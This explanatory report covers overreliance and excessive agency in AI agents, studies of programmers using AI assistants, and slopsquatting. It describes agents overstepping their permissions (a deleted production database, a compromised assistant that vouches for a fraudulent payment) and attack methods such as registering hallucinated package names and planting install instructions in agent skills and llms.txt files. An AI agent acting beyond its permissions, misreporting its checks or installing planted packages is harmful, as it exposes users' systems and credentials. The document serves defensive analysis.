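An approval step may be missing because the designer trusted the model too much, but the designer may also have forgotten it or removed it after customers complained about constant interruptions. The agent has the same power in all three cases, but *overreliance* describes the last two less well. A better model can also make an approval step unnecessary, whereas an unused permission serves no purpose however good the model is.

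### When the person approving trusts the agent

Human approval is the usual remedy for excessive autonomy, but it fails if the approver accepts whatever the agent proposes. *Are You Sure?* (2026) studied people working with agents that attackers had compromised, and only 8.6% of participants noticed the attack. In some scenarios, subject experts were more susceptible. Because the attackers were trying to deceive people, the figure may not apply to unintentional mistakes such as the dropped column. Even so, a company should not assume that an approval step will catch most problems.

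Making people aware of the risk may not be enough, since *Are You Sure?* also found that awareness often failed to change what they did. After practising on the researchers' training platform, more than 90% of the users who perceived the risk said they had become more cautious. But that figure is self-reported and doesn't measure how many attacks they later stopped.

Asking for approval too often can make the problem worse. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents that run on the OpenClaw software, describes "consent fatigue", in which people see so many requests that they click "agree" out of habit. The survey lists both consent fatigue and missing confirmations for sensitive actions under the exploitation of users' trust in an agent. Adding more requests is the obvious way to fix missing confirmations, but it can increase the fatigue.

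Reviewers also need enough time for each request. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and each request takes two minutes to check properly, the reviewer needs six hours and 40 minutes. A reviewer with an hour has 18 seconds per request. If the agent asks only about the ten changes that could destroy data, the same hour allows six minutes for each. OWASP's advice to require approval for high-impact actions, rather than all actions, therefore makes careful review more likely.

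*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that a human in the loop improves accountability only if that person has the authority, evidence, time and interface to act meaningfully. In the shop, a reviewer adds only a signature if they aren't allowed to reject changes or if they see only the agent's statement that the column is unused. An approval screen that automatically listed every program still reading the column would give the reviewer evidence that didn't come from the model, and would take seconds to read. It would also follow the recommendation in *Are You Sure?* that a warning should interrupt the user's work and be easy to verify.

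As an agent improves and its mistakes become rarer, reviewers may miss a larger share of them, as people did with rare targets in the visual search experiments. A company that reduces approvals to ten a day could occasionally insert a deliberately wrong change to check whether its reviewers still notice.

### What public incident records leave out

Classifying real failures is harder than classifying the four database examples. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogued 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents in *The Agent Incident Registry*, including actual harm and demonstrations of possible attacks. They judged that the agent acted in 380 events and that a person acted on model output in 36. In most of the rest, the AI system was the target. They marked the causal role as debatable in 113 records, almost a quarter.

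The counts do not show that excessive agency is ten times as common as overreliance. An agent can do harm even when its powers suit its job, and a person can act on wrong output even after a competent check. The registry also depends on what people choose to publish. Researchers' demonstrations and responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities account for 285 records, and security researchers are more likely to look for flaws in an agent than for lapses in human review. Kumar and colleagues warn that their counts are not failure rates, and disclose that their employer sells products for securing agents.

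Real harm occurred in 31 of the 36 cases in which a person acted on output, and in 124 of the 380 in which an agent acted. A researcher can show that an agent is vulnerable without hurting anyone, but the public seldom hears about a person's mistaken reliance until it has caused damage, so the difference doesn't mean that human decisions are more dangerous.

The registry also does not show that requiring approval prevents harm. Among its records of generative systems that acted, harm occurred in two of the 25 cases where the agent had to ask for confirmation, compared with 32 of the 59 where it was fully autonomous. But 23 of the 25 confirmation cases were responsible disclosures or research demonstrations, which rarely involve real harm whether or not the agent needs approval.

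The question about narrower powers is especially hard to answer from public accounts. Kumar and colleagues could not establish the agent's level of tool access in any of the 487 records. For 390 records, the sources also lacked information on whether the safeguards worked. A company investigating its own incident can look up the agent's permissions, but an outsider reading a news report often can't tell whether the agent had more access than it needed.

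### Separate classes or one assessment

The main reason to distinguish overreliance from excessive agency is that different people can fix them. A database administrator sets an agent's permissions, while the reviewers' manager decides how much time they have and what evidence they see. If the shop responds to the unread approval by cutting the agent's access, it may stop useful work and leave the reviewer's habits unchanged. Telling users to be more careful does very little about the agent with unnecessary write access, because the users never saw the command.

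Fixes for excessive agency are easier to test than fixes for overreliance. An administrator can remove a model's write access in an afternoon, then use the model's account to try to drop a column and confirm that the database rejects the attempt. Testing whether reviewers have become more careful takes longer, because the company has to give them outputs it knows are wrong and check whether they catch the errors.

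The reason to assess overreliance and excessive agency together is that both affect the size of the loss. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes, 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer accepts 14 of the wrong ones, as the hypothetical user in the first section did. At $50,000 each, the accepted errors cost $700,000. If better evidence helps the reviewer catch all but eight, the cost falls to $400,000. Suppose the developers instead let the agent hide columns but not drop them, so that each accepted error costs only $5,000 to undo. The total then falls to $70,000, even if the reviewer still accepts 14 errors. With both improvements, it falls to $40,000.

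An auditor who looks only at the agent might see that every change needs human approval and conclude that its autonomy is under control, without checking how many errors the reviewer accepts. A count of the reviewer's 14 accepted errors, on its own, doesn't show what each one could destroy. A company needs to know both to decide where best to spend its money.

Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, which also promotes the company's own products for managing agents, gives some support to joint assessment. It notes that a system can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a person would probably not approve, because its boundaries are unclear, its permissions are too broad or nobody has properly restricted its tools. But Microsoft overstates the case by describing agentic failures as bad outcomes that are rarely "bad output". All four versions of the database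 failure begin with the same bad output, and OWASP lists hallucination among the common triggers of excessive agency.

Assessing overreliance and excessive agency together is most useful before a company deploys an agent, when it can still choose between narrower permissions and better review. After an incident, classifying them separately is more useful, because someone has to decide whose work must change.

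### ASI09 and NIST's human-AI configuration

OWASP (2025) published a separate *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* on 9 December 2025. In the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) wrote that the project had already discussed excessive agency but needed to examine agent security in more depth. The new list has no entry called excessive agency. Related risks appear under several headings, including tool misuse (ASI02), identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) and rogue agents (ASI10). The launch post lists the loss of a production database at Replit under rogue agents.

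The closest entry to overreliance is ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe it as confident, polished explanations that mislead human operators into approving harmful actions. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides about the list, gives an example from a finance department. An AI assistant reports that a supplier payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements, but a false entry in its memory has corrupted the verification. The finance operator believes the report and approves a fraudulent payment.

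The operator is in the same position as the reviewer who approved the database change without reading it. An independent check of the payment could have exposed the fraud, and the assistant could not make the payment without approval. This is overreliance according to the two questions, although the company also has to repair the assistant's memory.

ASI09 is narrower than overreliance if it requires an attacker, and sources differ on whether it does. Sotiropoulos summarises the entry as attackers exploiting users' excessive trust, which would leave out a reviewer who approves an error that no attacker caused. *Human-Agent Trust Exploitation Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide from the security training company SecureFlag, describes the risk more broadly and includes unsafe designs. Kumar and colleagues also apply ASI09 when a person over-relies on output that is simply wrong and then takes the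 consequential action.

SecureFlag also points out that, because a human takes the final step, the log shows that an authorised person approved the payment but may contain nothing about the agent's recommendation. An investigator could easily blame the operator without learning what the operator had read. SecureFlag recommends tamper-evident logs that record the user's request, the agent's recommendation and the exact action the user approved. It also advises companies not to treat the model's explanation as a guarantee of safety.

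The agentic list can be less precise about an agent's power than the older entry on excessive agency. Kumar and colleagues use ASI02 when an agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely but within its granted privileges. That rule would cover both the agent whose job needed write access and the agent that was only supposed to describe the database. OWASP's three root causes separate them, because the first has too much autonomy and the second has permissions it should never have received.

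Human-AI configuration is one of 12 risks in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide to generative AI from the US government's standards agency. It covers arrangements and interactions that can lead people to over-rely on an AI system, treat it as human or become emotionally entangled with it. It also covers automation bias ("excessive deference to automated systems") and its opposite, avoiding a useful system without good reason. Rejecting every later change because of the lost column would therefore also fall under the NIST category, but not under ASI09.

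NIST treats wrong output as a separate risk, which it calls confabulation, and notes that automation bias can make this risk worse. In a footnote, it suggests one possible grouping, with confabulation under technical risks and human-AI configuration under misuse by humans. That grouping fits poorly with NIST's own definition of human-AI configuration, because the designer often decides how a person and an AI system are arranged, rather than the user.

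None of the 12 risks is called excessive agency. NIST published the guide in July 2024 and limited it to risks that already had empirical evidence, leaving out speculative risks from more advanced systems. The human-AI configuration category clearly covers the reviewer who approved the change without reading it. It arguably covers the designer who left out the approval step, because that too is an arrangement between people and a system. It is a poor fit for the agent that had write access even though its job was only to describe the database.

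## Experiments with programmers who used an AI assistant

Researchers usually test whether an AI assistant makes programmers less careful by giving one to some programmers and not to others. They then compare the two groups' code, their confidence in it and, in more recent studies, their understanding of it.

### Two experiments from 2022

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, recruited 54 people and randomly assigned them to work with or without an assistant. They analysed the results of 47 people, mostly university students, who passed a screening question and did not quit. Of these, 33 had an assistant based on OpenAI's codex-davinci-002, a model that turned a typed request into code, and 14 worked without it. Both groups could search the web. Participants had two hours to solve six short problems. The researchers scored only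 five of the problems because they decided the sixth was too vague. The table shows the share of each group whose answer was secure.

| Task | With assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

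In the folder task, the model's code usually checked that a path began with the right folder name but not where the path led, so a link inside the folder could still open a file outside it. Participants who avoided this mistake either already knew about it or learned of it while searching the web, which participants with an assistant may have done less.

On every task, assisted participants also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than unassisted participants did. Among those whose encryption code was insecure, participants with the assistant rated their code's security 3.5 on average, compared with 2.0 for those without it.

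Some participants checked the assistant's code. One received a message-signing function that would not run, worked out from the error messages that a line was missing, wrote tests, and submitted the function once it passed them. The tests only checked whether the function signed messages correctly, so they could not have revealed that it was insecure.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The unassisted group had only 14 people, so one person changes its percentages by seven points. When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and adjusted for programming experience, security classes and student status, the effect of the assistant fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056, against the usual threshold of 0.05). For the database task, they write that 7% of unassisted participants left the database open to injected commands, but their table gives 21%. The difference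 from the assisted group's 36% is significant only with the 7% figure.

*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found no such harm. The researchers gave 58 students two weeks and a set of basic tests to write a shopping-list program in C, with 11 functions to add, remove and sort through items. Half of the students also had an assistant, based on OpenAI's code-cushman-001, that suggested the next few lines as they typed. The researchers spent 66 person-hours reading the code and counted security bugs per line.

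The researchers concluded that assisted students produced severe bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than unassisted students did. The 10% is the largest increase the researchers chose to tolerate, not one they measured. The assisted group's measured rate was lower, by up to 22%. The statistical test ruled out an increase of more than 10% for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly failed to do so for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06).

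### Why the two results differ

The kind of mistake probably matters most. To sign a message safely, a programmer has to know which library to use, and the model often picked an unsafe one. The typical mistakes in the shopping-list program were ones that students often make without help, such as using a pointer without checking that it points to anything. The unassisted group averaged about two severe bugs in every function that compiled, so an assistant that made as many mistakes would have made little difference.

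Sandoval and colleagues traced each bug in the assisted group's code to its origin and found that students had written 63% of the bugs and 60% of the lines themselves, so the model's code was about as buggy as the students' own. The other experiment had one C task, and it was the only task where the assistant did no clear harm.

The studies also measured security differently. Perry and colleagues classified whole answers as secure or not, while Sandoval and colleagues counted bugs per line. Counting bugs per function instead reverses the direction of Sandoval's result. Assisted students had 2.21 severe bugs per compiling function, about 6% more than the 2.09 for unassisted students. If Sandoval and colleagues had classified each function as secure or insecure, most functions in both groups would probably have been insecure, which would have hidden any difference between the groups.

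The working conditions may also have affected how much participants thought about the code. In the first experiment, they requested whole answers that they could paste in, and they had two hours in total. In the second, they received short suggestions while writing their own code and had two weeks to reconsider them. Neither experiment varied these conditions separately, so it is unknown how much each contributed.

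Both models are long obsolete, so the percentages are a poor guide to the code that current assistants write. The finding about confidence is more lasting, and later researchers have retested it with better models.

### Later assistants and working developers

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, studied 44 professional developers. Each did one task with GitHub Copilot, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a different task without AI. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to let a desktop program count a user's unread Gmail messages through OAuth, which grants access to an account without revealing its password. The researchers told all participants that they would assess security as well as function.

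Copilot helped developers a great deal in writing code that worked. On the OAuth task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot succeeded, in 23 minutes on average. Only 10 of 22 succeeded without it, and they took 62 minutes. But no solution to either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot. None of the 44 programs for the encrypted connection checked that the server's certificate matched the server's name, so an attacker with a certificate for a different site could intercept the traffic.

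Few developers noticed that their solutions were insecure. On the OAuth task, two developers with Copilot and five without it said so, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is weaker evidence that assistants cause overconfidence, because most of the developers who worked without Copilot were overconfident too.

Only two of the 44 programmers deliberately raised security in their requests to Copilot. One asked it to review the finished code, received useful advice and stopped work without following it. The other asked it to double-check its answer, and Copilot removed a setting that would have made the code accept any certificate. Mousavi and colleagues later added a request for a security review to 38 saved sessions. Copilot fixed 13 of 14 cases in which the code used an outdated encryption standard or didn't specify one, but it fixed only 42% of the missing name checks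 and overlooked several of the OAuth flaws. A one-sentence request for a security review would therefore have been worthwhile but not sufficient.

Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, ran a larger experiment with 159 developers, many of them freelancers. They assigned a third to the free version of Google's Gemini, a third to the paid version and a third to no AI. Each developer built a small web application with user accounts, and the researchers gave the application one point for each of five common weaknesses it avoided. Working solutions averaged 1.81 points without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. None of the differences was statistically significant, although the one between paid Gemini and no AI came close (p = 0.065).

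Gemini seemed to help with some weaknesses but not others. Without AI, 40% of applications stored passwords insecurely, compared with about 19% with it. But more than 90% of the applications in every group were open to forged requests, in which another website makes a user's browser submit something the user did not intend. More experienced programmers wrote significantly more secure code, and several said they used their own knowledge to test Gemini's code. One participant said they trusted its code because they didn't know enough about security to tell whether it was insecure.

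These results do not show that people with an assistant are as careful as people without one. Suppose programmers working alone write a flaw into 40% of their functions and catch half of the flaws, which leaves 20% of functions flawed. An assistant that writes flaws into 20% of functions gives the same result if its users don't check its code at all. To measure carefulness separately, researchers have to give everyone the same code to check.

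### Reviewing code with an AI label

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) had 32 practitioners from 20 organisations review four Python files of about 77 lines each while a device tracked their eyes. The researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool called CodeForgeAI and showed the same passages to other participants without the label. People had written all the code before ChatGPT and Copilot came out.

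Participants spent longer looking at the labelled passages, up to 60% longer for more complex code. But the length of their eye movements did not change. The researchers used this length to measure thoroughness, since longer movements suggest that a reader is skimming. Twenty of the 32 participants said they judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria.

The result suggests that an AI label doesn't make reviewers careless, at least in an hour-long session with someone watching. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in all four files but didn't count how many the participants found, so the result doesn't show whether the extra time helped.

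*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept proposed code changes, some of which were wrong. Whether developers were told that an AI or a person had written a change made no statistically supported difference, but they accepted more of the wrong changes when the code was more complex. In a smaller experiment by Tang and colleagues, 28 students put more effort into some kinds of checking, and repaired code better, when they knew that a language model had written it.

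These experiments suggest that complexity is a bigger problem than misplaced faith in the word "AI". This fits the checking formula, because complex code takes longer to check, which raises c, and programmers are less likely to catch its mistakes, which lowers d. A company that only adds labels to generated code would change neither c nor d.

The way AI-written code looks may also affect how much of it programmers adopt. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) gave 173 programmers AI-written JavaScript with or without explanatory comments, then measured how closely the code they submitted resembled the AI's. The comments influenced how much of the code programmers adopted, whatever their level of expertise. Comments don't affect what a program does, so a reader should treat them as claims to check.

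*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers received code reviews written by a language model. With the reviews, they found more minor problems, but they didn't find a greater number of serious problems or save any time. The model's comments drew their attention to the places it mentioned. This is a mild version of the omission errors that Skitka's students made, since a reviewer who follows the model's comments has less attention left for anything they omit.

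Company logs cover far more decisions than any experiment. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 66,329 interactions between developers and an assistant at a large technology company. Developers tended to accept suggestions more often if they had accepted more in the past, and in projects where more had been accepted. This could reflect a habit of clicking "accept", or the assistant could work better for some people's tasks. Acceptance records alone can't distinguish these explanations, because they don't show how long anyone read the code or whether it was right.

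### Understanding code that an assistant wrote

People can only catch a mistake in code they understand. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether using an assistant affects that understanding. Their January paper, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, came out of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The researchers recruited 52 developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write full, correct answers to both tasks. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

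The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01), according to Anthropic. The assisted group finished about two minutes sooner on average. That difference was not significant, although four of the 26 unassisted developers ran out of time on the second program. The gap in quiz scores was largest for debugging, the skill a reviewer needs most. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the unassisted group learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

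Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years. The unassisted group did better at every level of experience.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the assisted group and sorted the developers by how they used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
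| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The seven developers who asked only about concepts scored almost as well as the unassisted group. Those who repeatedly asked the assistant to fix their code were slow and learned little. But the groups were tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions about code may have been better learners anyway. Anthropic therefore makes no causal claim about the six patterns.

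*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found something similar with logic puzzles. People who put more effort into solving the puzzles themselves improved more. How often they asked the AI for help made no difference once the researchers accounted for effort and initial ability, so counting requests to an assistant is a poor way to find out who relies on it too much.

The assistant's code in the Trio experiment was generally right, so the experiment did not measure overreliance in the strict sense. Developers who pasted the code in were accepting correct output, and the four who did nothing else finished first. However, relying on the assistant makes them less likely to catch errors if they later have to review Trio code that is wrong. A developer who decides one task at a time whether reading the code is worth the effort will overlook this later effect.

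The assistant in this experiment only answered questions in a chat window. Coding agents edit files themselves, and Shen and Tamkin expected them to reduce learning even more, because users spend less time working out what to ask. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) supports that prediction, as coding agents made participants more productive but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. When participants later had to extend their programs without the agent, their early advantage largely disappeared, according to a summary in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026).

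Participants understood an agent's code better when it was shorter and had a smaller proportion of comments, so comments may affect what programmers adopt without helping them understand it. The finding about understanding is only a correlation, though, and agents may write longer code with more comments when the problem is harder.

Interviews with developers help explain why agents' code is hard to review. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers said that they read their own code much faster than an agent's, and that agents produced a lot of code. They also felt they had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed other parts of the program. It is easier to accept all the changes, which the interface lets users do with one click.

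*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, showing that experienced users more often let it act without asking for approval but also interrupted it more often. They may have replaced routine approvals with closer attention when something looked wrong, or they may have noticed problems later. The paper also notes that researchers have usually studied code review and action approval separately, so little is known about whether developers who read an agent's code carefully are equally careful about the commands it asks to run.

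### From experiments to production

Because these researchers assigned the assistant at random, they can attribute differences between the groups to it, including the higher confidence in 2022 and the lower quiz scores in 2026. This depends on the unassisted group working without AI, which is becoming hard to arrange. In two early pilots of the Trio experiment, about 35% and 25% of the people assigned to work alone used AI anyway, despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Jost and colleagues ran their experiment remotely and could exclude only the people who reported breaking the rules. If others used AI without reporting it, the true difference between Gemini and no AI could be larger than the measured difference.

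These experiments can't show how often overreliance causes harm in live systems. Researchers choose tasks in which security mistakes are likely, because otherwise they would need thousands of participants to see any. So the fact that all the solutions in the Copilot study were insecure doesn't mean that all professional code is. Participants also work alone, on new programs of a few dozen or a few hundred lines, and lose nothing if the code fails. In a company, a colleague or an automated scanner might catch a flaw before release, but the programmer may be in more of a hurry and the code may be much harder to understand.

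A flaw rate also doesn't measure how much code people produce. One practitioner quoted in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* said that a week's work had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 with coding agents. If 300 lines became 15,000 and the number of flaws per line stayed the same, there would be 50 times as many flaws each week. An experiment that gives every participant the same small program to write would show no difference.

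*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that companies can observe at scale how people use AI, but not whether those people are gaining or losing skill, while experiments can measure skill only in small groups. The Trio quiz also came minutes after the task, so it can't show whether the developers who used the AI assistant would have caught up after a month of using the library at work.

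## Software packages that the model invented

For a common job such as reading a PDF, programmers usually install a package, a bundle of code that someone else wrote and published. Most public Python packages are on a registry called PyPI, and most JavaScript packages are on npm. In July 2026 PyPI listed about 857,000 package names and npm about 4.2 million, according to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026). When a programmer types "pip install" or "npm install" followed by a name, the computer downloads whatever package has that name.

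Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can publish malicious code under those names and wait for someone to install it, because anyone with an email address can publish a package and neither registry reviews first uploads.

### From an invented name to running code

The attacker asks a model ordinary programming questions and notes which recommended packages are missing from the registry. This costs little. Churilov spent an estimated $1,160 to collect about 200,000 answers from five models. The attacker then publishes a malicious package for free under one of the missing names. Later, a developer asks a similar question, gets the same name and installs the package. The install command would have failed with a "not found" message before the attacker registered the name.

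The attacker's code may run before the developer uses the package. Koi Security's *phantomraven npm malware hidden in invisible dependencies* explains that a package's author can include a script that npm runs during installation without prompting the developer. Such a script can search the computer for passwords and access tokens and send them to the attacker.

OWASP lists this attack among its misinformation scenarios. Security researchers call it slopsquatting. According to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), Seth Larson suggested the word in April 2025 during a conversation about registry logs. Those logs record requests for packages that don't exist. A registry could use them to find invented names, but an attacker who obtained them would learn which names people were already trying to install.

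In typosquatting, an older attack, the attacker registers a misspelling of a popular package and waits for someone to mistype the name. Durnas notes in *What is Slopsquatting?* that npm now blocks new names that look too much like existing ones. That rule gives less protection against slopsquatting, because many invented names don't closely resemble any real package.

### How often models invent packages

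The first large study was *We Have a Package for You!* by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025). They collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models, using questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and tasks based on descriptions of popular packages. They also asked each model which packages its code needed and compared the names with registry lists from January 2024.

Of the 2.23 million packages the models recommended, 19.7% did not exist. The nonexistent packages had 205,474 distinct names. The average share of nonexistent packages was 5.2% for commercial models, all three from OpenAI, and 21.7% for open ones. The true rates were probably somewhat higher, because any invented name that someone had already registered counted as real.

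Spracklen and colleagues then tested whether the inventions were random by rerunning 500 prompts that had produced an invented package, ten times each. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. The repeated names are useful to an attacker, who gains from registering a name only if the model suggests it again to a later developer.

Comparing several answers to the same prompt, as OWASP advised in 2023, won't expose an invented package name if the model gives it every time.

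Most of the models in that study are now obsolete. In April 2026 Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and in November checked the package names against the live registries. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, about the same rate as the commercial models of 2024. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was within the range of the others at 4.8%.

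Small open models still often invent packages. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that eight models, several of them small enough to run on an ordinary computer, invented an average of 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Giving the models relevant package information along with the question cut the average to 11.5%.

Churilov's rates may not apply to the newest models or to agents that look up packages before answering. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so the models' training data may have included them, which would make the rates too low.

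All five models that Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of four companies' models. Churilov suggests that the models learned some of the names from tutorials that refer to a package informally instead of by its registered name. If so, better training at one company won't stop the other companies' models from inventing them. Attackers can't register some of the 104 names, though, because the registries reserve or prohibit them.

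### Harmless tests in the real world

The best-known test began when Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, noticed that models kept recommending a Python package called huggingface-cli. The real tool of that name comes in a package called huggingface_hub. Lanyado published an empty package as huggingface-cli, and another with a nonsense name to show how many downloads came from automated scanners. Lanyado reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that huggingface-cli had more than 30,000 authentic downloads in three months. The AI Incident Database's *Bar Lanyado* page gives a lower figure, more than 15,000.

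The downloads show that people and programs will install an unverified package in large numbers, but not how many did so on a model's advice. Someone who knew the tool's name could easily have guessed that the package shared it. Others may have copied the command from installation instructions published by researchers at Alibaba.

A later case involved agents. On 14 January 2026 Charlie Eriksen of Aikido, a security company, registered react-codeshift, an npm package name that had never been used. The name blends two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced it to 47 "skills", text files with instructions for agents, that someone had generated with a language model and published in October 2025. At least two of them told the agent to run react-codeshift. By January the instruction was in 237 code repositories, and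 one copy was in Japanese.

After an initial burst of downloads from scanners, the package had one to four downloads a day. Eriksen plausibly attributes these to agents following the instructions, but download counts don't identify who made the requests. The count of 237 repositories overstates how many people made the mistake, because most were direct copies of the original and one user accounted for more than 30.

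*'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, July 2026) describes an attack in which researchers registered resources under names that AI assistants tend to invent. The assistants included Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI, and each ran the researchers' harmless code on test machines, according to Forkast.

Many websites now publish a file called llms.txt to guide AI agents. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that, in an August demonstration, researchers found such files on 120 domains referring to names nobody had registered. Within an hour of the researchers registering one of the package names, a Fortune 500 company's coding agent contacted their server, according to The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026). The name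 was already in the documentation, so the agent didn't need to invent it.

### Evidence of actual attacks

None of these demonstrations harmed anyone, and the evidence for real attacks is much weaker. In October 2025 Koi Security reported 126 malicious npm packages with more than 86,000 downloads, a campaign it called PhantomRaven. One was named unused-imports, similar to the real package eslint-plugin-unused-imports. Koi Security said the attacker had chosen names that models invent and that some victims had installed the packages on an AI's recommendation, but its report gives no example of a model recommending one.

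Some of the names have a simpler explanation. Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, found 88 more packages and suggest that many of them targeted developers who leave out the first part of a long package name, a mistake people can make without using a model.

The packages' author then told Misal and Raj that the work was security research, done without malicious intent. The packages do not appear to have stolen passwords or other credentials, but they secretly collected email addresses and details of companies' build systems, far more than a test would need, and nothing in them mentioned research. PhantomRaven was therefore a real intrusion, but it is poor evidence that criminals are profiting from invented names. Durnas, who treats unused-imports as a possible case of slopsquatting, concedes that nobody can prove what its publisher intended.

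*Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) reports a near miss at the software company Softjourn, where an engineer's coding agent recommended a package that the model had invented and an attacker had already filled with malware. Softjourn requires a manual check of every package an AI recommends, and the engineer stopped after seeing that the code repository was a few days old and had almost no downloads. Churchill's account is second-hand and doesn't name the package, so outsiders can't easily confirm it.

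Churilov looked for attacks more systematically by checking 2,282 invented names, and found that other people had registered 25 of them within about six months. npm had removed one of the 25 for containing malware, two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the other 22. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages before the test began. Attackers may have chosen those names for ordinary typosquatting, but if the registry makes them available again, attackers have a reason to reuse them because models still recommend them.

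The list of names that all the models invented was public by mistake from April to November 2026, yet people registered about 1% of the names on it, the same share as for unpublished names. This is mildly reassuring, but with so few names, the comparison could have detected only a very large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%.

### What each check catches

The usual advice, to confirm that a package exists before installing it, gives almost no protection against slopsquatting, because the attacker has already registered the invented name. The check catches only unregistered names, and the install command would fail on those anyway without doing harm.

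| Check | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Registry lookup | Names that nobody has registered | Names that an attacker has registered |
| Minimum package age | Malware published in the past few days | Malware that has been there for longer |
| Pinned versions and lockfile | Unexpected changes to packages already in use | A wrong package chosen at the start |
| Allow-list | Any package that nobody has approved | A bad package approved by mistake |

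A lookup helps somewhat when a developer writes instructions for other people or agents. It would have stopped react-codeshift from spreading, since the name was still unregistered when the skills were published. But many wrong names are already registered, so a lookup won't catch them. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer and flagged 179 package recommendations as suspect. About half were for packages that existed on PyPI. These may not all have been malicious, because the test flagged them only for suspicious descriptions and other details.

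*Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of tabula, which models recommend for extracting tables from PDFs. The developer actually needs tabula-py. The tabula package formats text tables, is unrelated to PDFs and was last updated in 2012, so it would pass both a lookup and any reasonable minimum age requirement.

A minimum package age, or cooldown, gives other people time to find malware before a company installs it. npm added a setting for this in February 2026, according to Datadog Security Labs' *dependency cooldowns*. Wiz's *Practical Package Security* estimates that a seven-day wait would have prevented more than 90% of recent attacks on packages. A cooldown may do less against slopsquatting, because an attacker can register a name and wait for the cooldown to pass. When Misal and Raj published their findings on 10 March 2026, 81 of their 88 packages were still on npm, and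 even the newest had been there for almost three weeks. The harmful code was on the package author's own server, so the author could change it at any time without affecting the package's age.

Developers "pin" a package by specifying the exact version they want. A lockfile records the versions of all the packages a project uses, usually with a digital fingerprint of each. This prevents a trusted package from changing unnoticed, but if a developer has already installed malware under an invented package name, colleagues who use the lockfile will install it too. A lockfile can still help if additions to it require approval. Wiz recommends that automated build systems use "npm ci", which follows the lockfile, because "npm install" can change it. Coding agents weaken this protection because they routinely rebuild lockfiles and add new packages, as *package security problems for ai agents* (2026)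 points out.

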